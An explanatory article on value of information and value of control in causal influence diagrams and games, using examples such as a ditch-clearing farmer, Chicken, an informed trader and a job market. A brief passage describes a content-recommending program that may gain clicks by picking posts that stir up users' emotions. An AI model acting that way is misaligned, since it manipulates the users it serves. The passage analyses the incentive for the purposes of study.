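# Value of information versus value of control over another agent's decisions

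## What is a probe, and how is a game drawn as an influence diagram?

In decision analysis, the value of information is the rise in an agent's best attainable expected utility when it can observe a variable before deciding. The value of control is the rise when the agent can set the variable. The variable can be a chance event, such as the weather, or another agent's decision, so an agent can gain by learning what someone else will choose or by changing that choice. Sometimes one action does both, which makes it hard to tell which gain made the action worthwhile.

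Two farmers' fields drain into one ditch. Each owns half of it and decides every spring whether to clear that half. The ditch runs well only if both do the work. One autumn, the first farmer clears her half out of season, which she has never done before, and watches whether her neighbour clears his. If he does, she learns something about him that will help her decide in spring. But seeing her half clean may also get him into the habit of clearing his own every year. Her autumn work could be worth doing because of what she learns about him or because it changes what he does.

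The farmer is the *prober*, the agent whose gains are at issue, and her neighbour is the *co-player*. A *probe* is an action whose effect on the co-player the prober can observe or exploit later. *Steering* means changing the co-player's later choices by one's own actions.

Decision theory treats an action that seeks information like any other action. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates this with an agent that has received a report and gives up 20 units to check for smoke. The check earns nothing directly, but it belongs to the optimal policy because the agent's next choice can depend on what it finds. The textbook adds that most actions also affect the world more directly. Unlike checking for smoke, which doesn't change the fire, clearing a ditch in full view of a neighbour may influence him.

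### The parts of a diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph in which following the arrows never leads back to the same node. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) builds it from chance nodes (events that no agent chooses), decision nodes and utility nodes. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its utility nodes. An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. All other arrows stand for causal effects. The graph gives only the structure, so calculating numerical results also requires a probability distribution for every node that is not a decision.

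We start with the spring alone and, for now, treat the neighbour's choice C as a chance node, with a 0.4 probability that he clears. The prober's choice D is a decision node, and arrows run from both C and D to her utility U. She gets 6 if both clear, 4 if only he does, 3 if neither does, and 1 if only she does. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into a choice. Without an arrow from C to D, she observes nothing before choosing, so her only non-random policies are "clear" and "leave". Clearing has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0, and leaving has an expected utility of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4, so she leaves her half uncleared.

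Now add the information link from C to D: he works first, and she can see his half before she decides. Two more policies become available. Doing as he does is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 3 = 4.2, and doing the opposite is worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. In general the expected utility of a policy π is

E_π[U] = Σ P(c) · π(d | o) · U(c, d),

where the sum runs over his choices c and hers d, and o is whatever she observes. The new link alters nothing about the neighbour or the ditch. It only enlarges the set of rules she can follow.

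The question about the autumn has no obvious answer because an onlooker sees the same clean ditch whether the probe informed her or changed his decision. Suppose, with the same payoffs, that he clears in spring after the probe, and that she expects this, clears too and gets 6. If he would have cleared anyway, then without the probe she would have left her half and got 4, so she gained 2 from knowing what he would do. If he would otherwise have left his half, she would have got 3, and her gain of 3 depends on his having changed his decision.

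With the autumn included, the diagram has six nodes.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come from | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | decision | – | whether the prober clears her half in autumn |
| T | chance | – | how willing a worker the neighbour is |
| R | chance | A, T | the state of his half at the end of autumn |
| C | chance | A, T | his choice in spring |
| D | decision | A, R | her choice in spring |
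| U | utility | A, C, D | her harvest, less her labour |

Apart from the cost of the labour, the probe A affects her utility along two paths. It affects what she knows when spring comes through R and D, and what he does through C. Without the arrow from A to C, she could still use the probe to test him but not to influence what he does.

### When an observation tells the prober something

No arrow runs from R to C, so in this diagram his autumn work does not cause his spring work, but the first still predicts the second because his temperament, T, influences both. The path R ← T → C is a *fork*, which carries information as long as the middle node is unobserved. The prober knows her own actions, so if she also knew his temperament, she would learn nothing more about C from R.

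The same is true of a *chain* of arrows. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends a calorie intake based on the user's step count. An estimate of walking distance, computed from the step count alone, is correlated with how active the user is, but the program gains nothing from the estimate because it already has the step count.

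When two arrows point into the same node, called a *collider*, observing that node has the opposite effect and opens the path. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, uses the example of a pavement that either rain or a sprinkler can wet. Once the season is known, the state of the sprinkler gives no information about rain. But someone who finds the pavement wet and then learns that the sprinkler was off has more reason to believe that it rained. The ditch contains a collider too, T → R ← A, so how much a reaction reveals depends on knowing what provoked it. Suppose a passer-by sees that the neighbour has dug out his half in October. If the passer-by then hears that the prober had not touched hers, the passer-by should think the neighbour a more willing worker than before, because nothing had prompted him.

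*D-separation* combines these patterns into one rule. A set Z of observed variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle node is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, so they are independent given Z whatever the probabilities are. If some path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z for some choices of probabilities, but may be independent for others. We can therefore show from the graph alone that an observation is useless, but we need the numbers to show that it is useful. The graph test for the value of information uses this rule.

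### Seeing a variable and setting it

Heckerman and Shachter contrast two beliefs about smoking in *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013, first published in 1994). One is that smoking causes lung cancer, so a person who takes it up raises their risk. The other is that a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, so smokers fall ill more often than other people, but taking up smoking adds no risk. The two beliefs can agree on every observed frequency and still imply opposite advice for someone deciding whether to smoke.

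Formally, choosing a variable's value is an intervention. A *hard intervention*, written do(X = x), fixes a variable at one value and cuts every arrow into it. If the prober sends a labourer to clear her neighbour's half in autumn, that is do(R = clean). The half is now clean whatever his temperament, so she can no longer learn anything from it about him or about the spring. Similarly, in the textbook example, an agent that makes or prevents smoke without seeing whether there is a fire can no longer take smoke as a sign of fire.

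A *soft intervention* replaces the rule that determines a variable but leaves the variable dependent on other things. If the neighbour signs a contract to clear in spring whenever she has cleared in autumn, his choice C still depends on hers, but by a different rule. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues also let a soft intervention add or remove the variable's parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. A habit is a rule for responding to circumstances, so a probe that changes a co-player's habits resembles a soft intervention more than a hard one.

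Real actions seldom affect only the variable they target. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman call an intervention on a variable *direct* only if all its effects on other uncertain variables pass through that variable. Their counterexample is a system upgrade, which should improve quality by fixing bugs but also introduces new ones. The autumn clearing is not direct either, because the prober may have meant only to provoke a reaction R, but a separate arrow runs from her action to the spring choice C.

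Probabilities alone are not enough to work out what this particular neighbour would have done this year had she left her half alone. For such questions, Everitt and colleagues (2021) use a structural version of the diagram, in which each chance variable is a fixed function of its parents and its own random term. One keeps the random terms as they were, changes the action, and recomputes everything downstream.

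### Two ways to draw the co-player

So far the neighbour's choices have been chance nodes, each with fixed probabilities given its parents. The probabilities for C may depend on A, so a co-player drawn this way can still change what he does in response to a probe. The drawing doesn't show why he responds as he does, or how his rule would change if he had reason to adopt another.

A *multi-agent influence diagram* gives every agent its own decision and utility nodes. Koller and Milch presented it as a compact way to write down large games, first in a symposium paper, *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001), and then in a journal article of the same title (2003). Suppose n landowners build along a road one after another, and each sees only what already stands immediately to the north. The diagram grows in proportion to n, while the usual game tree grows exponentially.

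Their introductory example is nearly a probe. Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob can see whether the tree is getting sick, but not why, and he can call a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing. Whether poisoning the tree benefits Alice depends on how likely Bob is to call the doctor when it looks sick, so she needs his decision rule before she can work out her own.

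A decision rule has the same form as the probability table of a chance node, so, as Koller and Milch point out, fixing a player's rule turns that player's decision into a chance node. Fixing every rule leaves an ordinary probabilistic model, from which each agent's expected utility can be calculated. When the rules are not fixed, one looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

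Hammond and colleagues draw a job market as a multi-agent influence diagram. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. The firm sees the degree but not the temperament, so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the firm's decision. The worker gains 5 from getting a job, and loses 1 by studying if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by making an offer to a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

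Suppose the firm has always hired only graduates, and the worker treats this rule as a chance node. Studying then gives the worker 4 or 3, depending on type, and not studying gives 0, so both types study. If only a quarter of workers are hard-working, the rule gives the firm 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 2 = −0.75 per applicant, while rejecting everyone would give it −0.25. A firm that can choose its rule will therefore drop this one, and the worker then loses by getting the degree. If more than a third of workers were hard-working, the firm would have no reason to change its rule, and the simpler drawing would give the right answer.

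A prober can safely use the simpler drawing under similar conditions, when the co-player's rule is known and nothing in the interaction gives the co-player a reason to revise it. The fuller drawing requires the co-player's utilities and an assumption about how the co-player picks a policy. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) reports that models combining causality and game theory have had few practical applications despite advances in theory, and these requirements may be part of the reason.

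### Where the diagrams come from

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and decision analysts took up influence diagrams in the early 1980s to lay out clients' problems. Ross Shachter in 1986 and James Matheson in 1990 added the value of control. Analysts explain the value of information as what one would pay a clairvoyant to reveal a variable, and the value of control as what one would pay a wizard to set it. Control is a causal notion, but Shachter and Heckerman recalled in 2010 that causality had long been "taboo" in the field and that scholars went to great lengths to avoid its vocabulary. The diagrams mostly served people with decisions to make until 2019, when researchers at the AI company DeepMind and their co-authors began using them to predict what a machine-learning system will try to observe or influence once it has been trained on an objective. Everitt and colleagues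 (2019) begin with the video game Pong, where a program has an incentive to learn which regions its opponent cannot reach and to send the ball there.

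## What is it worth to see another agent's choice, and what is it worth to change it?

Both gains are easiest to measure when the co-player's policy doesn't depend on what the prober knows about him or what power she has over him. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, describe fixing the rule for every decision but one as one of two ways to apply the theory of single decisions where several agents interact. They add that real policies often adapt, and a co-player who knows that someone is watching him may well act differently. If we assume for now that he doesn't, we can again treat his choice as a chance node, C.

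### A coordination game

The prober and the co-player each choose A or B. The prober gets 4 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The co-player is either an A-type, who always chooses A, or a B-type, who always chooses B. The prober thinks the two types are equally likely.

If she chooses without seeing his choice, her expected payoff is 0.5 × 4 = 2 from A and 0.5 × 2 = 1 from B, so she chooses A. If she can see his choice first, she matches it and expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. If she can set his choice, she sets it to A, chooses A herself and gets 4. Seeing his choice is therefore worth 3 − 2 = 1, and setting it is worth 4 − 2 = 2.

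The general formulas make the same comparisons. For a variable X and a decision D, the value of information is

VoI(X) = max_{π ∈ Π⁺} E_π[U] − max_{π ∈ Π⁻} E_π[U],

where Π⁻ contains the policies open to an agent that does not observe X, and Π⁺ is the larger set that becomes available with the link X → D. The value of control is

VoC(X) = max_{π, g} E_π[U_g] − max_π E_π[U],

where g is a new rule for X, and U_g is the utility when X follows that rule. The agent picks g and its own policy π together. Everitt and colleagues (2021) let g use anything that the old rule could use, namely X's parents and its own random term. "Always A" is one such rule, which happens to ignore all of them. Neither value can be negative, because an agent can disregard what it sees and can leave the old rule in place.

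The prober gains from seeing or changing the other agent's choice only when he is a B-type, because against an A-type she gets 4 in every case. Against a B-type she gets 0 if she chooses blind, 2 if she can see his choice and join him at B, and 4 if she can move him to A. The values of seeing and changing his choice therefore change differently as she becomes surer of his type.

| Probability of an A-type | Best value, choice unseen | Best value, choice seen | Best value, choice set | Value of information | Value of control |
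|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Both values are highest at one third, where A and B look equally good to her. But a prober who is certain she faces a B-type gains nothing by seeing his choice, and would still gain 2 by changing it. Information helps only an agent that is in doubt, while control can also help an agent that knows what the co-player will do and wants him to do something else.

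The two values do not add up to 3. A prober who can set his choice already knows it, so seeing it adds nothing for her. A prober who can already see his choice expects 3, so the power to set it adds only 1. The value of control therefore depends on what the agent gaining it already knows, which makes it hard to split the value of an action that provides both information and control.

### Hints and partial influence

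Few probers can see the other side's choice perfectly or control it fully. The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* notes that the value of information is an upper limit on the worth of a noisy sensor of the same variable, though the actual worth can be much lower. Suppose the prober gets a hint about the co-player's choice that is right with probability q, whichever type he is. After a hint of "B", choosing B earns her 2 with probability q, and choosing A earns her 4 with probability 1 − q, so switching to B is better only if q is above two thirds. A hint that is right 60% of the time is therefore worth nothing, even though it is correlated with his choice, because she should choose A whichever hint she gets. Above two thirds, the hint raises her expected utility to 3q, so a hint that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.4.

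Suppose instead that she can persuade a B-type to choose A with probability r. Her attempt doesn't affect A-types, and she never learns whether it worked. She was going to choose A anyway, so her expected utility rises from 2 to 2 + 2r. Persuading one B-type in five is worth 0.4, the same as the 80% hint, and any r above zero has some value.

That changes if A-types are rare. When only one co-player in five is an A-type, she starts out choosing B and expects 1.6. Perfect control would be worth 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, but persuasion that works less than a quarter of the time is worth nothing, because it doesn't change enough co-players' choices to make A her better choice. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) treats observing and controlling as two kinds of intervention on the same decision problem, and grades the quality of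 each on a scale from 0 to 1. They grade quality because a perfect intervention can have a high value when a slightly imperfect one has a low value, so an analyst who calculates only the perfect case may give bad advice.

The formula for control also assumes that the agent can change X without affecting anything else, so a prober who bullies the co-player into choosing A may suffer losses that the figure of 4 doesn't include.

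### The two graph tests

We often know the structure of a situation but not the numbers. For each of the two values, Everitt and colleagues (2021) prove that a test on the graph is sound and complete. *Sound* means that if a variable fails the test, its value is zero whatever the numbers are. *Complete* means that if a variable passes, some numbers make its value positive, so no other test on the graph alone could rule out more. Both tests apply to diagrams with a single decision.

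The test for the value of information has five steps:

1. Check that no directed path runs from the decision D to X. An agent cannot observe the result of a choice before making the choice.
2. Add the information link X → D, if it is not there already.
3. Find the utility nodes that D can affect.
4. Treat D and all the agent's other observations as known, but not X itself.
5. Look for an open path between X and one of those utility nodes, using the rules of d-separation. If there is none, observing X is worthless.

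An observation that passes is *requisite*, and so is its information link.

In the coordination game, the co-player's type T determines his choice C, and the graph is T → C → U ← D. No directed path leads from D to C, and D affects U, so only the paths between C and U are left to check. The arrow C → U has no middle node to block it, so C passes. T also passes, through the chain T → C → U, as long as the prober cannot see C. If she can see C, the chain is blocked there, and she can learn nothing more about U from his type.

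Soundness follows directly from d-separation. Completeness is harder to prove, because an open path shows only that X and the utility may be dependent, and a dependence need not matter to the decision. Suppose the co-player's choice of A added 3 to the prober's payoff, whatever she did. Seeing that choice would help her predict her payoff but wouldn't help her decide what to do. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing, for every graph that passes the test, a model in which observing X does raise the best attainable utility. They also correct Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt, which counted X itself among the known variables in the fourth step. Taken literally, that version can reject an observation that the agent needs.

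The test for the value of control has two steps:

1. Apply the information test to every information link in the diagram and delete the links that fail. What remains is the *minimal reduction*.
2. Look for a directed path from X to a utility node in the minimal reduction. If there is none, controlling X is worthless.

When the prober moves blind, the coordination game has no information links to delete. C passes because the arrow C → U is a directed path. T also passes. A prober who could turn every B-type into an A-type would get 4, the same as if she had set the choice directly.

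The deletion step matters when an agent can observe something irrelevant. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after reading the weather forecast and noticing whether the newspaper has come. A directed path runs from the newspaper through his decision to the grass. But the newspaper has no bearing on the weather, so the link from the newspaper to his decision fails the information test, and deleting it breaks the path. Mr Jones therefore gains nothing from controlling newspaper deliveries, though he might well value control over the forecast if he could use it to make the forecast more accurate.

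Information can travel against the direction of a causal arrow, but influence only travels forwards. Many variables are worth both observing and controlling, or neither, but Everitt and colleagues (2019) give two exceptions, using the program that recommends a calorie intake from a step count. Dirty gym clothes are a sign of exercise, so observing them helps the program, but making them dirty in some other way would not make the user fitter. Control over the skill of the fitness tracker's designer has value because a more skilful designer would have built a better tracker, but learning about the designer is useless if the program already knows the tracker's software.

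Passing either test does not show how large the value is. The 60% hint, for example, passes the information test because it depends on the co-player's type, but with these payoffs it is worth nothing. Everitt and colleagues (2021) say that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

### An informed trader

Control was worth twice as much as information in the coordination game, but information is worth more in the next example, where the co-player is a trader who knows more than the prober. One of two assets is about to rise, and the prober thinks either is equally likely to rise. The trader buys the right one 80% of the time, and his trade is too small to move the price. The prober bets on one of the assets, winning 1 if it rises and losing 1 if it doesn't.

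Without seeing his trade, she expects 0 from either bet. If she sees it, she bets on the same asset and expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so seeing the trade is worth 0.6. Changing a trade that she cannot see is worth nothing, because what he buys affects neither which asset rises nor which one she bets on.

The graph tests agree with these figures. Let W be the asset that will rise. W affects the trader's choice C and the prober's payoff U, so the graph has the arrows W → C and W → U, along with D → U. The path C ← W → U is a fork and is open because the prober has not seen W, so the trade passes the information test. No arrow leaves C, so the trade fails the control test.

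According to the textbook, controlling a variable is worth at least as much as observing it if the agent also observes whatever the variable used to depend on. Without that observation, control can be worth less, even though an agent that sets a variable knows its value. In the textbook's fire-alarm problem, the agent must decide whether to call the fire service, and its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. Letting it control the smoke and see the fire raises this to −2.0, and the whole improvement comes from seeing the fire. If the agent has to set the smoke without seeing the fire, its expected utility drops to −23.2, which is worse than having no control, because the smoke is no longer a sign of fire.

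If the prober can see the trade, it passes the control test that it failed when she could not see it. The link C → D is requisite, so the deletion step keeps it, and C → D → U is a directed path.

What she could gain depends on the kind of control. If she ordered the trader to buy a particular asset, she would learn nothing from his purchase and her expected utility would fall from 0.6 to 0, so she would pay nothing for that power. Under the formula, though, she can choose his rule, and the rule can depend on W. If he always bought the asset that was going to rise, she could copy him and win 1 every time. That is an improvement of 0.4, and no rule could do better, because 1 is the most a bet can pay. She could bring this about without knowing W herself, for example by paying for better research on his side.

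All of the 0.4 comes from better information. A trader who was always wrong would be just as useful to her, since she could bet against him. She cares only how reliably his purchase indicates which asset will rise. Learning W directly, in addition to seeing the trade, would also be worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

Shachter and Heckerman make the same point with a company that chooses its inventory after seeing a forecast of demand. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" would not increase profits, because it does not bring in customers. The company would rather improve the forecast. If the forecast can take as many values as demand can, the best possible forecast is as good as a clairvoyant.

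### Intervening for direct control and for information

The power to set the co-player's choice was valuable in both games, but for different reasons. Everitt and colleagues (2019) separate the reasons by following the paths in the graph. They say that an agent has an *intervention incentive* on a variable if its value of control is positive, and they divide these incentives into two kinds:

- The incentive is *direct* if a directed path runs from X to a utility node without passing through the agent's own decision. The agent wants X to take certain values because of what follows from them.
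- The incentive is *indirect* if the directed path does pass through the decision, and a further path, one that is not directed, connects X to a utility node and stays open given the decision and everything the agent observes. The agent wants X to tell it more.

The further path is needed because a path from X through the decision shows only that X can change what the agent does. That helps the agent only if X provides information about something else that affects its utility.

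In the trader's case, the only directed path from the visible trade is C → D → U, which passes through the prober's decision. The further path, C ← W → U, is open. The incentive is therefore indirect. This agrees with the arithmetic, in which control is worth 0.4 and all of that value comes from better information.

In the coordination game where the prober can already see the co-player's choice C, she has a direct incentive to control it, because the arrow C → U bypasses her decision. Another path runs through her decision, but it gives her no indirect incentive, because C is not evidence of anything else she cares about. C's only other neighbour is the co-player's type, which affects her only through C. Control over a visible choice is therefore worth 4 − 3 = 1 in this game, all of it from direct control.

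The fitness program has incentives of both kinds. Its incentive to raise physical activity is direct, because more activity would make the user fitter whatever the program recommended. Its incentive to upgrade the tracker software is indirect, since new software could help only by making the step count more accurate. The further path runs from the software to the step count, back to physical activity, and on to fitness. The step count is a collider on that path, and the path is open because the program observes it.

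One variable can provide both kinds of incentive. If the trader bought enough to push up the price, there would also be an arrow from C to U, and the prober could want to influence his trades both for their effect on the price and for the signal they give. Everitt and colleagues (2019) show that every intervention incentive belongs to at least one of the two kinds. But the classification depends only on which paths exist, so it does not measure how much each kind contributes when a gain comes from both.

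### Whether the prober can exert the influence

The value of control is what an agent would gain from a power it may not have. It is the right quantity for an analyst deciding whether such a power is worth buying, but a poor guide to what the agent will do without that power. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to the 2019 definition, under which a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it cannot bring the resignation about. The value of information has the same weakness, since a pilot has an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

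The prober in the coordination game is in the same position as the chess program. Setting the co-player's choice would be worth 2 to her, but her own choice between A and B cannot affect his.

Carey and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower concept, which Everitt and colleagues (2021) call an *instrumental control incentive*. It depends on whether the agent's own decision makes a difference to its utility by way of X. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy π* and has observed o. Take some other decision d that it could have made. Let X have the value that it would have had under d, and leave everything else responding to the decision that the agent actually made. Write U_{X_d} for the resulting utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some such d gives

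E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E_{π*}[U | o].

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive to control X using two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it through every other route. The incentive is present if changing only the first copy changes the agent's utility. Statisticians who study how causes produce their effects call this change in utility a *natural indirect effect*.

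If we change the coordination game so that the prober chooses first and in the open, and the co-player copies her, she chooses A, he follows, and she gets 4. To apply the definition, we keep her own choice at A but have him respond as if she had chosen B. He then chooses B and she gets 0 instead of 4, so she has an instrumental control incentive on his choice. She has no such incentive in the original game, because he would have done the same thing whichever choice he responded to, and her utility would not have changed.

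An instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if the graph has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision cannot reach X, then X is the same under every d. If X cannot reach a utility node, changing X does not affect the agent's utility. This test does not require deleting useless information links, because a path that starts at the only decision never returns to it.

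Everitt and colleagues (2021) apply the tests to a program that picks posts for a user and scores points for clicks. The user's original opinions pass the control test, since other opinions might have led to more clicks. But the program picks posts too late to affect those opinions, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them. The user's opinions after reading the posts pass both tests. For instance, a user in an emotional state may be easier to predict, so the program may earn more clicks by picking posts that stir up strong feelings.

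An agent has no instrumental control incentive on a variable that does not affect its utility, even if every optimal policy changes that variable. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines a separate *impact incentive* that covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence is useful to the agent or a side effect.

The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so an agent can have an instrumental control incentive even when her influence hurts her. Suppose the prober again chooses first, but the co-player is contrary and chooses A 60% of the time after she has chosen A, and 90% of the time after she has chosen B. Choosing A gives her 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and choosing B gives her 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she chooses A. If she could choose A while he responded as though she had chosen B, she would expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The two figures differ,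 so she has an instrumental control incentive on his choice, although her influence on him lowers her expected utility by 1.2. Carey's thesis introduces the concept more narrowly, as the case where an agent can increase its expected utility by influencing a variable, which would exclude this co-player. Whether a prober benefits from her influence depends on the sign of the difference, which has to be calculated.

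## What changes when the co-player anticipates being observed or influenced?

The formulas for the two values hold the co-player's policy fixed when the prober gains a new power. If he knows about that power and adapts to it, she can end up worse off with information than without it. This can happen in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, they crash and both get 0.

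Suppose each driver swerves half the time. Each then expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2 from swerving and 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 from going straight. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the prober's expected payoff is 2. If she sees the co-player's move before choosing her own, without his knowing, she can go straight when he swerves and swerve when he goes straight. Her expected payoff rises to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, so the secret observation is worth 0.5 to her.

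If he knows that she will see his move, he has no reason to keep mixing. He works out that she will swerve if she sees him going straight, so he goes straight. He gets 4 and she gets 1. The open look lowers her payoff by 1, although it shows her his move just as the secret look would have.

If she can set his move, she makes him swerve, goes straight and gets 4, a gain of 2. She can gain the same 2 without controlling his move if she commits to going straight, for example by locking her steering wheel where he can see it, because his best response is then to swerve. If she locks the wheel in secret, he still swerves only half the time and she still expects 2, so her whole gain from the visible lock comes from his response to it.

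These figures use the mixed equilibrium as the baseline, but Chicken has two other equilibria. In one, the prober always goes straight and the co-player always swerves, so the prober gets 4. In the other, the roles are reversed and the prober gets 1.

| What the prober can do | Gain from the mixed equilibrium (2) | Gain if she was going straight (4) | Gain if he was going straight (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
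| See his move secretly | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| See his move openly | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Set his move | +2 | 0 | +3 |
| Commit secretly to going straight | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Commit visibly to going straight | +2 | 0 | +3 |

The value of information in Chicken depends on which equilibrium the drivers would otherwise have played. A prober already in their preferred equilibrium gains nothing from control and could lose a lot by openly observing the other driver, while a prober in their worse equilibrium loses nothing by observing.

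The figure for the open look also depends on how we solve the new game. It has another Nash equilibrium, in which she plans to go straight whatever she sees, and he swerves because he expects this. But if he went straight anyway, carrying out her threat would give her 0, while swerving would give her 1. Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means the policies must form an equilibrium in every part of the game that could be played on its own.

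### Policies as nodes in the graph

An ordinary influence diagram cannot show that the co-player drives differently because she can see him. *Mechanised games*, which Hammond and colleagues introduced, give every variable an extra parent that holds the rule it follows. This parent is a *policy node* for a decision and a *parameter node*, which holds the probabilities or payoffs, for a chance or utility node. Arrows run into an agent's policy node from everything that affects its choice of policy, including other agents' policies. These arrows may form a loop, which an ordinary diagram forbids. In Chicken, each driver's best policy depends on the other's, so an arrow runs each way between the two policy nodes.

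A mechanised game also needs a *rationality relation* for each decision, which specifies the policies the agent might adopt given the inputs to its policy node. The relation could allow any best response, or any policy close enough to the best. Because the relation may allow several policies, and a loop may have several solutions, a question about the game can have several answers, one for each equilibrium.

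The extra nodes let us distinguish two kinds of intervention. A *post-policy* intervention comes after the agents have fixed their policies, so we solve the game and then alter it. A *pre-policy* intervention comes before, so we alter the game and then solve it, and the agents can adapt. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference lies in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in the order of moves in the game.

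Their job market example shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, everyone goes to university, and the firm hires only graduates. Then a lottery replaces the workers' choice and sends a random half of them to university. If the firm knows about the lottery, it knows that a degree is unrelated to temperament. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 from hiring a random worker and −0.5 from rejecting one, so it hires everybody. Studying lowers a worker's payoff by 1.5 on average and half of them study, so a worker expects 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. If the firm isn't told about the lottery, it keeps rejecting people without degrees, and a worker expects only 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75.

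A graph test shows which policies an agent has to take into account. In Koller and Milch's version, the co-player's policy matters to the prober's decision D if a path from his policy node to a utility node that D can affect stays open when D and everything she observes are treated as known. When the drivers in Chicken move at the same time, the path from his policy through his move C to her utility is open, and so is the corresponding path from her policy to his utility, so each player has to consider the other's policy. If she sees his move, C is known and blocks the first path, so she needs to know only what he did, not his policy. He still needs to know her policy because he moves first, so the dependence now runs only from her policy to his.

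That arrow does not show who benefits. Suppose the two instead play a matching game in which each shows heads or tails, and she wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If she openly looks at his coin first, the arrow is the same, but here her expected payoff rises from 0 to 1.

Hammond and colleagues extend the test to parameter nodes and to other rationality relations. If we require only best responses, not subgame perfection, a policy also matters when it affects how likely the agent's observations are, because a best response can prescribe anything in situations that never arise. In Chicken with an open look, this restores the arrow from his policy to hers. The weaker requirement also allows policies that subgame perfection rules out, such as her threat to go straight whatever he does.

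### Changes that only some agents know about

The secret look is neither pre-policy nor post-policy for the game as a whole, because the prober can adapt to it and the co-player cannot. As Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, point out, earlier work assumed that either every agent knew about an intervention or none did. They let each agent know about any subset of the changes. They also prove that every intervention on a game can be built from four basic operations:

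- replacing the rule of an ordinary variable, which can include adding or removing arrows into it
- replacing what a policy or parameter node contains, or how an agent selects its policy
- adding a variable
- removing a variable

We find the outcome by applying the changes in stages. At each stage we solve the current game, fix the policies of the agents who won't learn of any later changes, and then make the next change. For the secret look, we solve Chicken, fix the co-player's policy at half and half, add the information link from C to D, and solve again for the prober alone. For the open look, we add the link first and then solve for both players.

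Offering two players a reward can increase their joint loss if only one of them knows about it. Mishra and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each lose 1 if both stay silent and 2 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer loses nothing and the other loses 5. Both therefore betray, and together they lose 4. Then Alice, but not Bob, is told that mutual silence will cost them nothing. Silence is now as good for her as betrayal if Bob stays silent, so she might choose either. If she picks at random while Bob still betrays, their expected joint loss rises to 4.5. The result is the same whether or not the offer is genuine, because they never receive the reward when Bob betrays.

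The co-player in Chicken may also come to suspect that the prober can secretly see his move. Suppose he thinks she can see it with probability s, and she knows he thinks this. If she can see it, he gets 4 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so going straight is better by 3. If she can't, swerving is better by at most 1, and only if she goes straight. He therefore does best to go straight whenever 3s is greater than 1 − s, that is, when s is above one quarter. She then gets 1 whether she looks or not. When s is below one quarter, there is still an equilibrium in which he swerves half the time and the look is worth 0.5. Even a prober who never looks can lose 1 if the co-player thinks it likely enough that she does.

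### When information hurts its holder

Economists described harmful information long before anyone drew these graphs. In 1971, Jack Hirshleifer explained how a public forecast can make it impossible to insure against a loss. Suppose hail will ruin the crop of one of two growers, each is equally at risk, and both dislike risk. They would agree to share whatever survives. But if a forecast names the unlucky grower before they sign, the lucky one will refuse. Before the forecast, both would therefore prefer that nobody publish it.

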